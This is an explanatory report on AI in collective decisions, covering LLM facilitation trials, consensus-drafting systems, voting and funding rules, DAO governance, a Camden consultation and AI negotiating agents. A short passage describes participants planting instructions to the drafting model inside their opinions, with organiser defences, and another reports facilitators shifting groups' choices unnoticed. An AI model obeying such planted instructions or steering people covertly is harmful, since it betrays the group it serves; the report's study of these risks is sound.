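In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. Each person saw six facts about each candidate, four of which the others also saw. Each person's own facts pointed to a different candidate, so a group could find the right one only by pooling what its members knew. In two thirds of the groups, a model followed the chat and scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for an alternative.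 It sent the highest-scoring message if the score was above 70 out of 100. The model was not given the facts about the candidates.

Without the facilitator, 15 of 46 groups chose correctly, compared with 26 of 46 both when its messages went to the whole group and when each member received them privately. The samples are small, so the true effect could be anywhere from slight to very large. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and the odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high with a facilitator. Part of the gain may therefore come from groups agreeing more readily rather than being better informed. The private version gives another reason to suspect this, since groups that used it shared an average of 1.9 privately held facts about the right candidate, not significantly more than the 1.7 shared without a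 facilitator. Groups with a shared facilitator shared 2.3.

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) also found that a language model facilitator led people to share more of what they knew. Groups with this facilitator shared 2.9 more facts on average than groups with no facilitator. The increase was 0.4 with a human facilitator and 1.3 with a single written message, and neither was significant.

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, asked groups of three to divide a donation budget among charities, a problem with no right answer, with 7,200 dollars of real money at stake. Each person proposed a split before and after a five-minute group discussion. In the larger of the two studies, 675 people went through rounds with a facilitator that mainly summarised, with one that watched for problems such as drifting off topic, and with none. Neither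 facilitator significantly increased agreement. The researchers had chosen the sample size to detect even small effects, so a large benefit is unlikely, at least in discussions that short.

Participants still preferred having a facilitator, mainly because they felt it made the discussion more inclusive. But neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed more equal participation, and Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". The facilitators also shifted the share given to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points, and participants reported more trust in the process in the same conditions. The analysis of these shifts was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the result on agreement. However, an organiser would not detect such a shift by asking people whether they were satisfied.

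Together, the trials suggest that a facilitator helps more when members hold different information than when they want different things. A group divided over values may do better with a draft to criticise, as with the Habermas Machine, but no trial here directly compares a facilitator with a draft.

Researchers often can't separate the AI's effect from other influences in larger events. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* describes deliberative polls, which survey people before and after they discuss an issue, in six middle-income countries. Software ran video discussions among 8 to 10 people, managing the queue of speakers, encouraging quiet participants and stepping in when someone was uncivil. The control group seems only to have answered the surveys. If so, any difference between the groups would reflect the briefing materials, the expert panels and some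 ten hours of involvement as well as the software moderator.

Before relying on such a tool, an organiser can run a small controlled trial in which half of the groups work without the AI, to see whether it has any effect. Parisi and colleagues used Deliberate Lab, a free, open-source platform on which researchers can build sessions from ready-made stages such as surveys, timed chats and elections, without writing code. They can also add a language model as a participant or mediator by giving it written instructions, and download the transcripts afterwards. Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025) report in *Deliberate Lab* that 88 experimenters created 597 experiments with 9,195 participants in the platform's first 12 months of public access.

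### When one statement is not enough

A statement meant to represent a thousand people is hard to check. The developers of the Habermas Machine propose splitting them into 100 tables of ten. The system would draft a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for all ten clusters. Participants could inspect the result at each level. The proposal is untested, and it could leave out the views of a thinly spread minority. If a hundred people share an objection and one of them sits at each table, every table's statement might omit it, and the objection would not reach the next level.

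A group can also publish several statements. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish et al., 2023) shows how to choose a small set of statements, or slate, that represents a group proportionally. *Habermolt* (2026), which proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, treats this work as a theoretical foundation for AI mediators.

Suppose there are 20 residents and room for four statements, so each statement should represent five people. A language model searches for the statement that some group of five residents supports most strongly, where a group's support is the lowest rating any member gives. The procedure adds that statement to the slate, sets those five people aside as represented, and repeats the search among the rest.

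Suppose 12 of the residents want a new road, 8 oppose it, and both sides feel strongly. The four most popular statements might all favour the road, but under this procedure two statements represent ten of the supporters and one represents five of the opponents. The fourth has to suit the remaining two supporters and three opponents, so it will probably be a compromise.

If everyone in a subgroup large enough to fill one place on the slate, here any five people, would rate some possible statement at least 4 out of 5, the method guarantees that at least one of them will rate their assigned statement 4 or higher. At the start of the first round in which the method sets aside any of the five, all five are still available, so it could choose the statement they all rate 4 or higher. It chooses the statement with the strongest support, so everyone it sets aside in that round, including at least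 one of the five, must rate the chosen statement 4 or higher.

The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because one satisfied member is enough to meet it and a group of four has no protection. It also assumes that the model finds the best statement and predicts ratings correctly. Still, the Habermas Machine has no comparable guarantee. Its developers made sure that no two candidate statements were identical but did not otherwise try to make them diverse.

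### Whether agreement is the right goal

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine overrates agreement and leaves people with little to do but produce opinions and rate them. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites another critic, Volpe, who points out that Habermas himself did not want deliberation organised around consensus. On this view of democracy, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) also sets out, a decision's legitimacy depends on the quality of the reasoning behind it, and adding up preferences is not enough. A poorly informed group might endorse a poorly informed statement. The developers acknowledge that they deliberately left the quality of people's information out of the original design.

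They reply that common ground need not mean consensus. A statement could record where the group agrees and where it disagrees, which would give the group an agenda for its next discussion, and participants can always reject the draft. This is good advice for anyone using such a system, but it does not fully answer the criticism of the one they tested. That system chooses whatever it predicts people will endorse, so it may choose a vague text that offends nobody over a sharp account of a disagreement. In their 2026 review, Tessler and colleagues themselves warn that the method might produce short, bland statements in large groups.

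The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a different objection in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. According to MINT's short summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that participants may trust the system because they misunderstand how it works. People may think the statement is objective, when it depends on how the designers chose to rank statements and tuned the models. The voting age example supports this argument. Many elections instead eliminate the option with the fewest first choices and transfer its votes. That rule would eliminate Q, its one supporter's vote would go to P, and P would beat R by 3 to 2. The same five opinions therefore lead to full reform under one rule and to a cautious compromise under the other. Parisi and colleagues' participants trusted facilitators that were shifting their decisions, which suggests that the worry is realistic.

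The developers propose explaining the method to participants, showing them their predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes. They also found no link between bias in the statements and how participants' opinions moved. This is some reassurance that the machine was not swaying people, but it doesn't show which rule to use for counting the rankings. An organiser can publish the rule beforehand, then count the same rankings by another rule to see whether the winner changes.

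Language models also tend to predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, so the system could misrepresent them before any vote takes place. Letting participants correct their predicted rankings would help here too.

Critics also object that the system collects people's views separately instead of having them talk to one another. An article in Communications of the ACM notes that the *Science* study did not measure whether participants came to respect, trust or understand one another. Pearce, a former labour organiser, worries that people will lose the skill of negotiating if they stop practising it. The developers answer that people may be more candid when nobody is judging them, and that a discussion small enough for everyone to talk leaves out many of the people the decision affects. Which consideration matters more depends on whether the participants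 must work together afterwards. Neighbours who must carry out a plan together need some trust in one another, and a well-drafted statement is a poor substitute for it. The loss is much smaller for thousands of strangers commenting on a proposed law, since they would never have met anyway.

### Running a session

Forethought's sketch of fast facilitation is meant for groups of 3 to 300 people, who take part whenever it suits them. Combined with the lessons of the trials, it gives roughly this procedure:

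1. Write down the question, what the statement is for and how the count will work, including how to break ties. Collect any background documents.
2. Have the system interview each person briefly and in private. Show people a summary of their own view so that they can correct it.
3. Have the system map the main considerations and the points of agreement and disagreement, and look up disputed facts. A person should check the facts.
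4. Go back to those whose answers are most likely to change the picture, such as the only member with experience of the problem.
5. Circulate the map for corrections.
6. Offer several draft statements. Let people rank them, criticise the winner and rank the revised versions. The *Science* experiments stopped after one revision, but an important decision may deserve more.
7. Ask everyone whether they accept the final text, and record the objections of those who don't. If the result is to be binding, the group still needs a proper vote.

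Forethought suggests that groups uneasy about letting an AI system make decisions start by using it only to prepare for meetings, for instance by drafting an agenda and listing the issues that need live discussion.

Some problems can be found by reading the statement. If nobody objects to it, the organiser should ask which decisions it would rule out, since a statement that rules out nothing settles nothing. The organiser should also be able to trace every claim to something a participant said, because a model can invent opinions. Other problems appear only in the records. People's own rankings may differ widely from the predicted ones, particularly within one part of the group. A few participants may also have written most of the words, even if participants report that everyone was heard.

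Participants may also try to steer the result. In the voting age example, suppose one of the two people who favour P pretends to hate the compromise, so the system predicts the ranking P, R, Q. R now beats Q by 3 to 2, and the majorities form a circle in which all three statements tie. If the organiser breaks the tie at random, P has a one-in-three chance of winning, compared with no chance if the person had been honest. The trick is risky because R has the same chance, and it requires a good guess about the others' views. But people who use the same system repeatedly may learn how to exploit it. The developers call for more research on detecting insincere opinions and on rules that reward honesty.

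A cruder way to manipulate the statement is to include instructions to the model in one's opinion, such as an order to put a certain demand first. Forethought thinks a transparent process may be enough, since participants can then look for abuse themselves. If the contributions have to stay private, the organiser can read them before the model does and rerun the drafting without any that look suspicious. In a group of a hundred, leaving out one person should barely change the statement.

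## Taking the decision: voting rules and the platforms that run them

A group needs a rule for choosing among its options. When there are only two, there is a strong case for simple majority. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that always gives a result (possibly a tie), treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets one voter's change of mind break a tie.

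This no longer holds when there is a third option. Suppose 100 residents are deciding what to do with a vacant plot. Forty want a car park, 35 a playground and 25 a garden, and the playground and garden supporters all like the car park least. If everyone has one vote, the car park wins, although 60 people think it is the worst choice. Approval voting lets people tick every option they find acceptable. If all 25 garden supporters also tick the playground, and 20 of the playground supporters also tick the garden, the playground gets 60 ticks, the garden 45 and the car park 40. The rule is easy to explain and the ticks are easy to count, but ticking a second choice can help it beat the first. If the playground and garden supporters all tick only their favourite to avoid this, the car park wins again.

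### Consent and delegation

Small groups that have to carry out their own decisions often use consent instead. A proposal passes unless somebody has a serious, reasoned objection, even if it isn't what most members would prefer. Loomio, a web tool from a New Zealand cooperative, suits this process. A member starts a discussion and turns it into a proposal with a deadline, and the others agree, abstain, disagree or block, usually with a sentence of explanation.

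Consent protects minorities, but it also favours the status quo. Reaching it gets harder quickly as groups grow. If each member independently has a 2 per cent chance of blocking a proposal, a group of ten passes it 82 per cent of the time and a group of a hundred only 13 per cent.

In larger groups, most members have no time to study most questions. Delegated voting, or liquid democracy, lets each member vote directly or hand their vote to someone they trust, who may pass it on. Members can choose different delegates for different subjects and take their votes back at any time. The idea became well known when Germany's Pirate Party adopted LiquidFeedback, a German program from 2009.

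Delegation can make a group's decisions worse even when everyone chooses a better-informed delegate. Suppose nine members each have a 60 per cent chance of picking the right answer to a factual question, and their errors are independent. Their majority is right about 73 per cent of the time. If all nine delegate their votes to one expert who is right 70 per cent of the time, the group does slightly worse, because individual errors can no longer cancel out. Kling and colleagues (2015), in *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*, found that a few "super-voters" in the Pirate Party held enough delegations to have a great deal of power. In practice they mostly voted with the majority, but other super-voters might not do so under the same rule.

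### Paying for votes with credits

Quadratic voting takes much more account of how strongly people feel than the rules above do. Each person gets a budget of credits to spread over several questions, and casting n votes on any one question costs n² credits. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. With 100 credits, a person can cast ten votes on a single question or five on each of four.

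Because the cost is the square of the number of votes, each additional vote costs more than the last. The first costs 1 credit, the second 3 more and the third 5 more, so people stop when the next vote isn't worth its price, and someone who cares twice as much buys roughly twice as many. If every vote cost the same, a person who found the first worth buying would keep buying, and the few who care most would outvote everyone else.

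Suppose 60 residents mildly favour sending traffic down a side street and buy one vote each, while the 40 who live there buy two. The plan fails by 80 votes to 60, although it would have passed on a headcount, and each of the 40 has spent 4 credits that they can't use on other questions. In 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used this method to rank the spending bills they wanted to pass. But the rule assumes that people act alone. One person spends 100 credits to cast ten votes, while ten friends who agree to vote together can cast ten votes for 1 credit each.

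### Quadratic funding in numbers

Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl applied the same idea to donations. In quadratic funding, people donate to projects and a sponsor adds money from a matching pool, so that each project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations.

| Gifts | Sum of square roots | Project's total | Paid by the sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people give $1 each | 100 | $10,000 | $9,900 |
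| One person gives $100 | 10 | $100 | nothing |
| One person gives $1 from each of 100 accounts | 100 | $10,000 | $9,900 |

The first two rows show the purpose of the formula. Both projects raised $100 from donors, but the first evidently matters to a hundred people, so it gets a hundred times as much.

The formula also deals with free riding. If S is the sum of the square roots of the contributions, one more dollar from someone who has already given g raises the project's total by about S/√g dollars. In the first section's example, every dollar spent on the shared facility was worth 20 cents to each of the ten firms, so no firm had a reason to pay. If all ten give equal amounts, S/√g is 10. The next dollar from any firm then adds ten dollars to the facility, which is worth two dollars to that firm, so it gains by giving. The sponsor has to provide the difference. If each firm gives $10,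 the facility gets $1,000, of which $900 comes from the sponsor.

The third row shows the weakness. A donor who splits $100 over 100 accounts turns it into $10,000, and if the donor also owns the project, the profit is $9,900. In general, $100 split evenly over k accounts yields 100 × k dollars. A cap on the pool limits the sponsor's loss but shifts some of it to honest projects. If the pool holds only $9,900 and an honest project with 100 real donors giving $1 each competes with the fake one, each project is entitled to the whole pool and gets $4,950. The fake accounts have cost the honest project half its match. Any quadratic scheme therefore depends on how well it checks that each account belongs to a different person.

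### Letting a market decide

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a more radical rule, futarchy, in which people vote on what they want to achieve and a betting market decides how to achieve it. Suppose a town has voted to judge its policies by the percentage of shops in use two years later, and someone proposes closing the high street to cars. The town opens two markets for a contract that pays one cent for every percentage point of shops in use. Trades in the first market count only if the town closes the street, and trades in the second only if it doesn't. If the contract costs 86 cents in the first market and 82 in the second, traders expect closure to help, so the town goes ahead. It cancels every trade in the second market, returns the money, and pays out on the first market two years later.

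Betting markets are attractive because people who know something can profit by revealing it, while people who are confident but wrong lose money. Someone who tries to push the price up dishonestly gives others a chance to profit by betting against them. This protection depends on having enough informed traders, and few local questions would attract them. The chosen measure may also leave out things that people care about, such as air quality.

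A subtler problem is that the first price estimates how the shops will do *if* the town closes the street, which may differ from the effect of closing it. If the council tends to close streets only when business is booming, the price will be high because of the boom. Letting the price alone decide reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because prices also move with news about the economy. MetaDAO, a blockchain-based organisation that started in 2023, makes decisions by futarchy and uses the price of its own token as the measure.

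### The platforms

Most public bodies and associations run simpler rules than these, on platforms that combine discussion, proposals and voting.

| Platform | Who uses it | What people can do on it |
|---|---|---|
| Decidim | Barcelona, where it began, and the French National Assembly's petition site | Make proposals, sign petitions, divide a budget, follow meetings |
| Consul | Madrid, where it began, and other local governments | Propose, debate, vote, divide a budget |
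| Go Vocal (formerly CitizenLab) | Local governments that buy it as a service | Answer surveys, post ideas, comment, vote |
| Loomio | Cooperatives, associations and other self-governing groups | Discuss in threads, hold polls, agree or block |
| Snapshot | Blockchain-based organisations | Vote with a weight that usually depends on tokens held |

AI plays little part in how these platforms reach a result. *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum, 2026) lists no AI role for Loomio and only a planned one for Consul. Go Vocal uses AI to summarise comments for the officials who read them. De Liddo and colleagues think that most online deliberation still runs on generic tools such as video calls and shared documents.

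More importantly, the outcome of a vote on these platforms is usually only advice, unlike the outcome at a polling station. In July 2025 a petition against a new farming law collected more than two million signatures on the French National Assembly's site. Half a million is enough for the Assembly to hold a debate, but no number of signatures obliges it to vote on repeal. In Madrid, a proposal needed the support of 1 per cent of residents over 16 before it could go to a public vote, which is probably a large part of why almost none of the residents' proposals became policy. An organiser should decide what happens to a winning option before choosing a platform, and tell participants.

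### Voting with tokens

A vote in a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) can move money directly, because the DAO keeps its funds and rules in programs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Members usually have votes in proportion to the tokens they own. Snapshot lets them vote without paying a transaction fee. It reads how many tokens each account held at a fixed moment, and members then sign their choices. It can count votes by simple majority, approval, ranking or quadratic voting. Because these votes take place off the ledger, a small group of trusted members often has to carry out the result. Other DAOs vote on the ledger itself, and the program carries out the result.

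Voting power in DAOs is very concentrated. Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, looked at ten large DAOs in 2022 and found that in several, less than 1 per cent of token holders had 90 per cent of the voting power. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (Feichtinger et al., 2023) also found highly concentrated voting rights in the 21 DAOs it studied.

Low turnout makes this worse. In July 2024 a group of token holders in Compound, a lending service, proposed moving about $24 million worth of its tokens into a scheme of their own. They won by roughly 682,000 votes to 634,000. Holders of about 13 per cent of the ten million Compound tokens voted, and less than 7 per cent was enough to win. After an outcry, the group agreed to drop the plan in return for concessions. Someone with a few hundred tokens has good reason to free ride by not voting, because they would have to read a long technical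 proposal and have almost no chance of changing the result.

AI delegates could spare members the work of reading proposals, and several DAOs have taken an interest. The NEAR Foundation, which supports the NEAR blockchain, said in 2025 that it was developing AI delegates that would learn members' preferences and vote for them. There is little evidence on how well such delegates vote. *DAO-AI* (2025) built an AI voter, ran it on more than 3,000 past proposals and reported that its choices agreed strongly with the actual outcomes. This is a weak test, because in a DAO where nine in ten proposals pass, a program that always votes yes would match 90 per cent of outcomes. A better test would be to have members study proposals and say how they would have voted, then compare their answers with the delegate's, especially on contested proposals.

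Delegates would raise turnout, but they might also reduce the number of independent judgements, as in the example of the nine voters and their expert. If a thousand members used the same model, its mistakes would no longer cancel out, and a proposal whose wording misled that model could win a thousand votes at once.

### A whole process: Waves in Camden

A vote is one step in a longer process, and the London borough of Camden recently went through all the steps. Between September 2025 and March 2026 the council consulted residents on adult social care, which is help with daily life for people who need it because of age, illness or disability. This was the first trial of Waves, a consultation model from the think tank Demos and its partners that alternates between the whole public and a small panel. The delivery budget was £31,500, excluding staff time and evaluation, according to the council's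 report, *Who Cares?* (2026).

In the first phase, more than 1,200 residents used Remesh, the platform that predicts how people would vote on answers they haven't seen, to say what would matter most if they or someone they loved needed care. Their 2,235 answers became ten themes, led by choice and control. *Digital Democracy*, a page by Waves director Carl Miller, describes a design that uses bridging to find common ground. Camden seems to have skipped this step in the first phase, because the council had unresolved technical questions about Remesh's predicted votes and consensus scores and decided not to use them.

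For the second phase, the Sortition Foundation, which selects people for citizens' assemblies, randomly chose 50 residents to reflect the borough's make-up. It drew them from nearly 800 people who had taken part in the first phase and volunteered to continue, so the panel matched Camden's mix of ages and ethnicities more closely than its residents' level of interest in the subject. The 41 who came heard from experts and proposed 142 actions, which the organisers condensed to 71.

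The panel then had to rank the 71 ideas, and this went badly. It used PSi, an audio platform that puts people into small rooms to discuss and vote, and eliminates the least popular ideas after each round. Each person discussed only some of the ideas during the four ten-minute rounds. Discussing all 71 would have left 34 seconds for each. Camden Council called the ranking premature and puts more trust in the panel's ranking of the ten themes, which more of the participants had discussed.

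PSi was also supposed to save money by letting groups run their own discussions, but staff still had to step in. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports that some rooms were silent at first but improved with practice, and that 83 to 93 per cent of participants felt able to share their views. Still, several participants found ten to fifteen minutes without a facilitator too long.

In the third phase, the council published a summary and surveyed the public on what the panel should consider next. About half of the 1,123 people who opened the survey finished it. Thirty of the 41 panellists then returned for a final twelve hours of discussion, this time entirely on Zoom. They agreed that 73 per cent support would count as consensus. They wrote 28 expectations, grouped by who should meet them: individuals, communities, care workers, the council and central government. Each group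 of expectations received between 83 and 97 per cent support.

With 30 people voting, that is between 25 and 29 of them, which is a clear result. But they had drafted the texts themselves and could still amend them, and the vote didn't make them choose between expectations. "Fair & Sustainable Funding" and "Support & Celebrate Carers" could both pass easily. The panel had discussed funding trade-offs, but the council can't tell from the result which expectations residents would give up last. Voting with a limited budget of credits would have produced less agreement, but the result would have been more useful for setting priorities.

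The council has committed itself to little so far. Camden Council's *We Care* (2026), the paper that officials put to the cabinet on 6 July, asked members to note the findings and sought no formal decision. An AI-written summary of the meeting, Open Council Network's *Cabinet* (2026), records that members noted the findings, agreed to promote them nationally and recommended a debate in the full council. The council also promised better information about care, starting in summer 2026, and an autumn meeting to tell participants what had happened as a result. The findings are to shape its next social care strategy, due for approval in 2027. Any action that needs new spending on services will require a separate business case.

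The main test will be the strategy, which residents can compare with the 28 expectations. The council has already learned from the exercise that its services are less visible than it thought, since most of the 71 ideas were things it already did, and a vote could not have shown this. More than half of the first-phase participants had never taken part in a council decision. Camden attributes the participation numbers more to its outreach through community groups than to the technology, and it still prefers meetings that are at least partly in person.

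### Testing the rules before adopting them

Every rule in this section has a weak point that someone could have found by studying the rule, such as the split donation or the low turnout that let a small bloc win. Charter tech is AI that looks for such weak points in a constitution, a set of bylaws or a treaty before a group adopts it.

It would look for loopholes like the following. Suppose an association of 100 members requires a two-thirds majority to change its rules but admits new members by a simple majority. A faction of 51 can't change the rules, but it can admit 47 supporters, which gives it 98 of 147 votes, exactly two thirds. Each rule looks sensible alone, and you see the loophole only when you read them together. The usual fixes are to require a larger majority for admission or make new members wait before they can vote on the rules.

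Forethought sketches a "governance dynamics analyser" for this job. It would first turn the text of the rules into a structured map of roles, permissions, thresholds, transfers of power and appeals, asking for clarification where the text is ambiguous. It would then forecast the rules' likely effects, search for ways to abuse them and suggest safer wording that keeps the drafters' intention. A simpler program could monitor an organisation's documents in the background and raise an alert only when a proposed rule looked likely to cause trouble.

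The search for abuses could be anything from one reading by a language model to a simulation in which many AI agents, some of them hostile, act under the proposed rules. The simulation is better at finding loopholes that take several steps to exploit, but it can only find abuses that the simulated agents are able to carry out, and real people bring resources from outside. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed enough tokens for a few seconds to outvote everyone else in Beanstalk, a blockchain-based lending project, and drained it of about 180 million dollars. A simulation in which agents voted only with tokens they owned would have missed this attack.

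No trial has yet shown how many real loopholes such a tool catches or how many false alarms it raises. Forethought suggests starting with DAOs and open-source software projects, which change their rules often enough for researchers to compare a tool's predictions with what happened. Another suggestion is to collect past failures, such as the Beanstalk attack, so that developers could check whether a tool would have caught them.

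A group can do a rough version of this today by giving a language model the draft rules and asking for the exact steps that would let as few members as possible seize control or block every decision. A person then has to check each step against the text, because models sometimes rely on powers that the rules don't grant. The same method works for anyone who wants to exploit the rules, which is why Forethought thinks charter tech is safe only if it is widely available. If the group runs the test before the vote, it can still fix a loophole by ordinary amendment, but afterwards it may need the consent of the people who benefit from it.

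## Letting AI agents find partners and negotiate for people

Many useful agreements never come to a vote, because they concern only two or three parties. A tenant and a landlord agree on a rent, or two firms agree on a delivery date. Somebody still has to find the other party, decide what to ask for and haggle, and many people would rather accept a poor deal than spend a week on it. An AI delegate can do this work for its principal. Forethought's sketches of automated negotiation and background networking, taken together, suggest four steps:

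1. The delegate reads the relevant documents and asks its principal about whatever it is least sure of, such as the lowest acceptable price.
2. It looks for possible partners, unless the principal already has one.
3. It exchanges offers with the other side's delegate, directly or through a neutral mediator. If an important question comes up and it can't confidently predict the principal's answer, it goes back and asks.
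4. It returns with a proposal and explains the trade-offs and why getting more would be difficult. The principal accepts, refuses or sends it back.

Forethought suggests trying AI negotiation first on something like the office thermostat setting. An even simpler start is an app that helps one person think through their position without contacting the other side. AI delegates from different companies need common technical standards before they can exchange offers.

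### Learning what the principal wants

The person an agent represents can check an interview more easily than a profile that software builds from their emails, social media posts and chatbot conversations, but few people will sit through a long interview.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) gives an idea of how much an agent can learn about a person from a short conversation. The company asked employees in six offices to bring a book to give away. Each person chatted with Anthropic's language model, Claude, for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and a Claude agent then traded for them with other people's agents. The participants also ranked ten books themselves, and the agent's ranking agreed with its person's on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but it still seems a weak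 basis for an expensive purchase. The market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their participants, and less because of how they traded.

In an earlier trial, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an agent bought the man it represented a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had guessed his taste almost perfectly but didn't know he had that snowboard. Checking with him before buying would have prevented the mistake, but the trial allowed no contact between agents and people once trading began. Anthropic says nobody should deploy agents that way in the real world.

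Staying in touch with the delegate can also improve the terms. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 simulated negotiations with eight models and seven bargaining games. In one version, the delegate worked alone from a written description of its user's preferences. In the other, it had to learn them by talking to the user, played by a language model. It could also consult the user during the negotiation and needed the user's consent to close a deal. Delegates with a user obtained payouts 13.7 per cent higher on average. There was no gain when the user replied only with phrases like "I'll leave it to you", and the gain was 7 per cent when the user took a full part only in the opening conversation.

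The gains came mostly from games with one thing to divide. The user's side did 36 per cent better in a simple sale, but there was no significant effect in two games where the players split several items they valued differently. In a simple sale, one side's extra money comes from the other side, and Pan and colleagues gave only one side a user. If users on both sides stayed involved, much of the gain might cancel out.

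### Finding a partner

In Forethought's sketch of background networking, individuals and groups join a registry of wishes, where they either state what they want or let software infer it from their accounts. Delegates continuously search the registry for members whose wants and offers fit together. When a delegate finds a promising match, it notifies both principals or starts exploring the deal itself, revealing only enough about each to show whether the match is worth pursuing.

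But a useful registry has to hold very sensitive information. A nurse who would change jobs for regular hours, for example, may want other hospitals to find her without her present employer knowing she is looking. If the registry is too open, employers, stalkers and governments can search it, but if it is completely private, companies can find partners for price-fixing without anyone noticing. Forethought suggests a filter that controls who may see which facts, but says it doesn't know how best to handle this trade-off. It expects someone to build such registries anyway, and would rather that people who care about privacy started early.

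Even with a careful filter, the nurse's employer could post a fake vacancy with regular hours and see who matches. The registry could make this harder by limiting how many searches each member can run and by revealing a name only after both sides have agreed to be introduced.

Forethought thinks current systems could do the matching and that people would pay for it, much as they pay brokers. But users will find few matches until many people have joined, so Forethought suggests starting with one community or working with existing matchmakers such as recruiters.

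More possible partners don't always lead to a better deal, because the agent still has to choose among them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft researchers, simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with agents for restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. Each customer wanted certain items and features, such as outdoor seating, at the lowest price. When the software gave each customer's agent the three best-matching businesses, the best models came very close to the ideal result. They did noticeably worse with a keyword search, though the leading commercial models still got better results than a customer who knew every price but not which businesses had the right features.

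Showing the agents more search results made their choices worse. Going from three results to a hundred cut customers' total gains by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. These models are all at least a year old, so the effect sizes may be out of date. An organiser can test a current agent for the same weakness by giving it the same request twice, once with a short list of results and once with a long one.

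### Why a mediator cannot find every deal

Once a buyer and a seller have met, they need a price between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. Suppose both tell a mediator their limits in confidence, and the mediator sets the price halfway between them. Even though the limits stay secret, each side can still gain by misreporting its own, because each report moves the price.

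Suppose a buyer would pay up to 80 and knows only that the seller's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Suppose also that the seller reports this cost honestly. If the buyer reports 80, a deal happens 80 per cent of the time at an average price of 60, so the buyer gains 16 on average. If the buyer claims a limit of 53, a deal happens only 53 per cent of the time, but the average price falls to 40 and the buyer gains about 21 on average. The seller has the same reason to overstate its cost.

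When both sides bluff as well as they can and expect the other to do the same, one stable outcome is that a buyer reports two thirds of the true limit plus 8⅓, and a seller reports two thirds of the true cost plus 25. In the first section's example, a seller would accept 60 and a buyer would pay up to 80. The seller would report 65 and the buyer about 62, so the mediator would find no deal.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure can at once guarantee a trade whenever the buyer values the thing more than the seller does, leave both sides willing to take part, and do without outside money. Their theorem applies when each side's price limit is private and neither can be sure in advance that a deal is worthwhile.

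A mediator can make honest reporting the best strategy for both sides by giving each a price that doesn't depend on its own report. The buyer pays the seller's cost, and the seller receives the buyer's value. If the cost is 60 and the value is 80, the mediator collects 60, pays out 80 and loses the entire gain from the trade. To break even, it can add a margin of 25 on each side, so that the buyer pays the seller's cost plus 25 and the seller receives the buyer's value minus 25. They trade only if the gap between value and cost is at least 25. The mediator earns 20 on a gap of 30 and loses 20 on a gap of 70. The average gap among these trades is 50, so the mediator breaks even on average.

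Requiring a margin prevents some worthwhile trades. If value and cost are independent and each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, value exceeds cost by g with probability density 1 − g. The average gain from making every worthwhile trade is therefore the integral of g(1 − g) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. With a margin of 1/4, the integral starts at 1/4, which lowers the average gain by 5/192 to 9/64.

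| | Trade whenever value exceeds cost | Trade only if the gap is at least 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a pair trades | 1/2 | 9/32 |
| Average gain per pair | 1/6 | 9/64 |
| Mediator's average result per pair, if honesty pays | loses 1/6 | breaks even |

The rule keeps about 84 per cent of the possible gain, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other rule does better in this case. It loses 44 per cent of the worthwhile trades, but those are the least valuable ones.

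A mediator that hears both sides' secrets must therefore sometimes refuse to reveal a deal that is good for both, and it must stick to the refusal, because people who learn that it relents again have a reason to bluff. Software whose code both sides can inspect may be better at this than a human mediator, who would be tempted to mention that the two sides are close.

The loss shrinks when the same firms trade many times, because the mediator can check their reports for patterns. A buyer whose limits really range from 0 to 100 can't honestly report less than 50 in every one of a hundred trades. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that a rule limiting how often each report can be used gets close to the ideal when it links enough decisions. More buyers and sellers also help, because competition limits what any of them can gain by bluffing, so good matchmaking makes bargaining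 easier too.

Adding issues to a negotiation can widen the gap between the buyer's value and the seller's cost enough to exceed the margin. Suppose the seller could deliver a week early at a cost of 5, and this would be worth 30 to the buyer. The gap rises from 20 to 45, and the deal that the mediator had to refuse now goes through, although each side can bluff about delivery too.

### Whether stronger agents get better deals

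Anthropic's Project Deal provides the best evidence so far because its participants traded real possessions. In December 2025, 69 employees in San Francisco talked to Claude for less than ten minutes each about what they might sell or buy. Each had 100 dollars to spend. Their agents then posted offers and haggled in plain language on the company's messaging system. The agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars, and the employees met afterwards to hand over the goods.

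Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, and only one counted for the real exchange. In two versions, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Participants didn't know about this difference until the end.

| What Anthropic measured | Opus compared with Haiku | Clearly more than chance? |
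|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | about 2 more | yes |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | yes |
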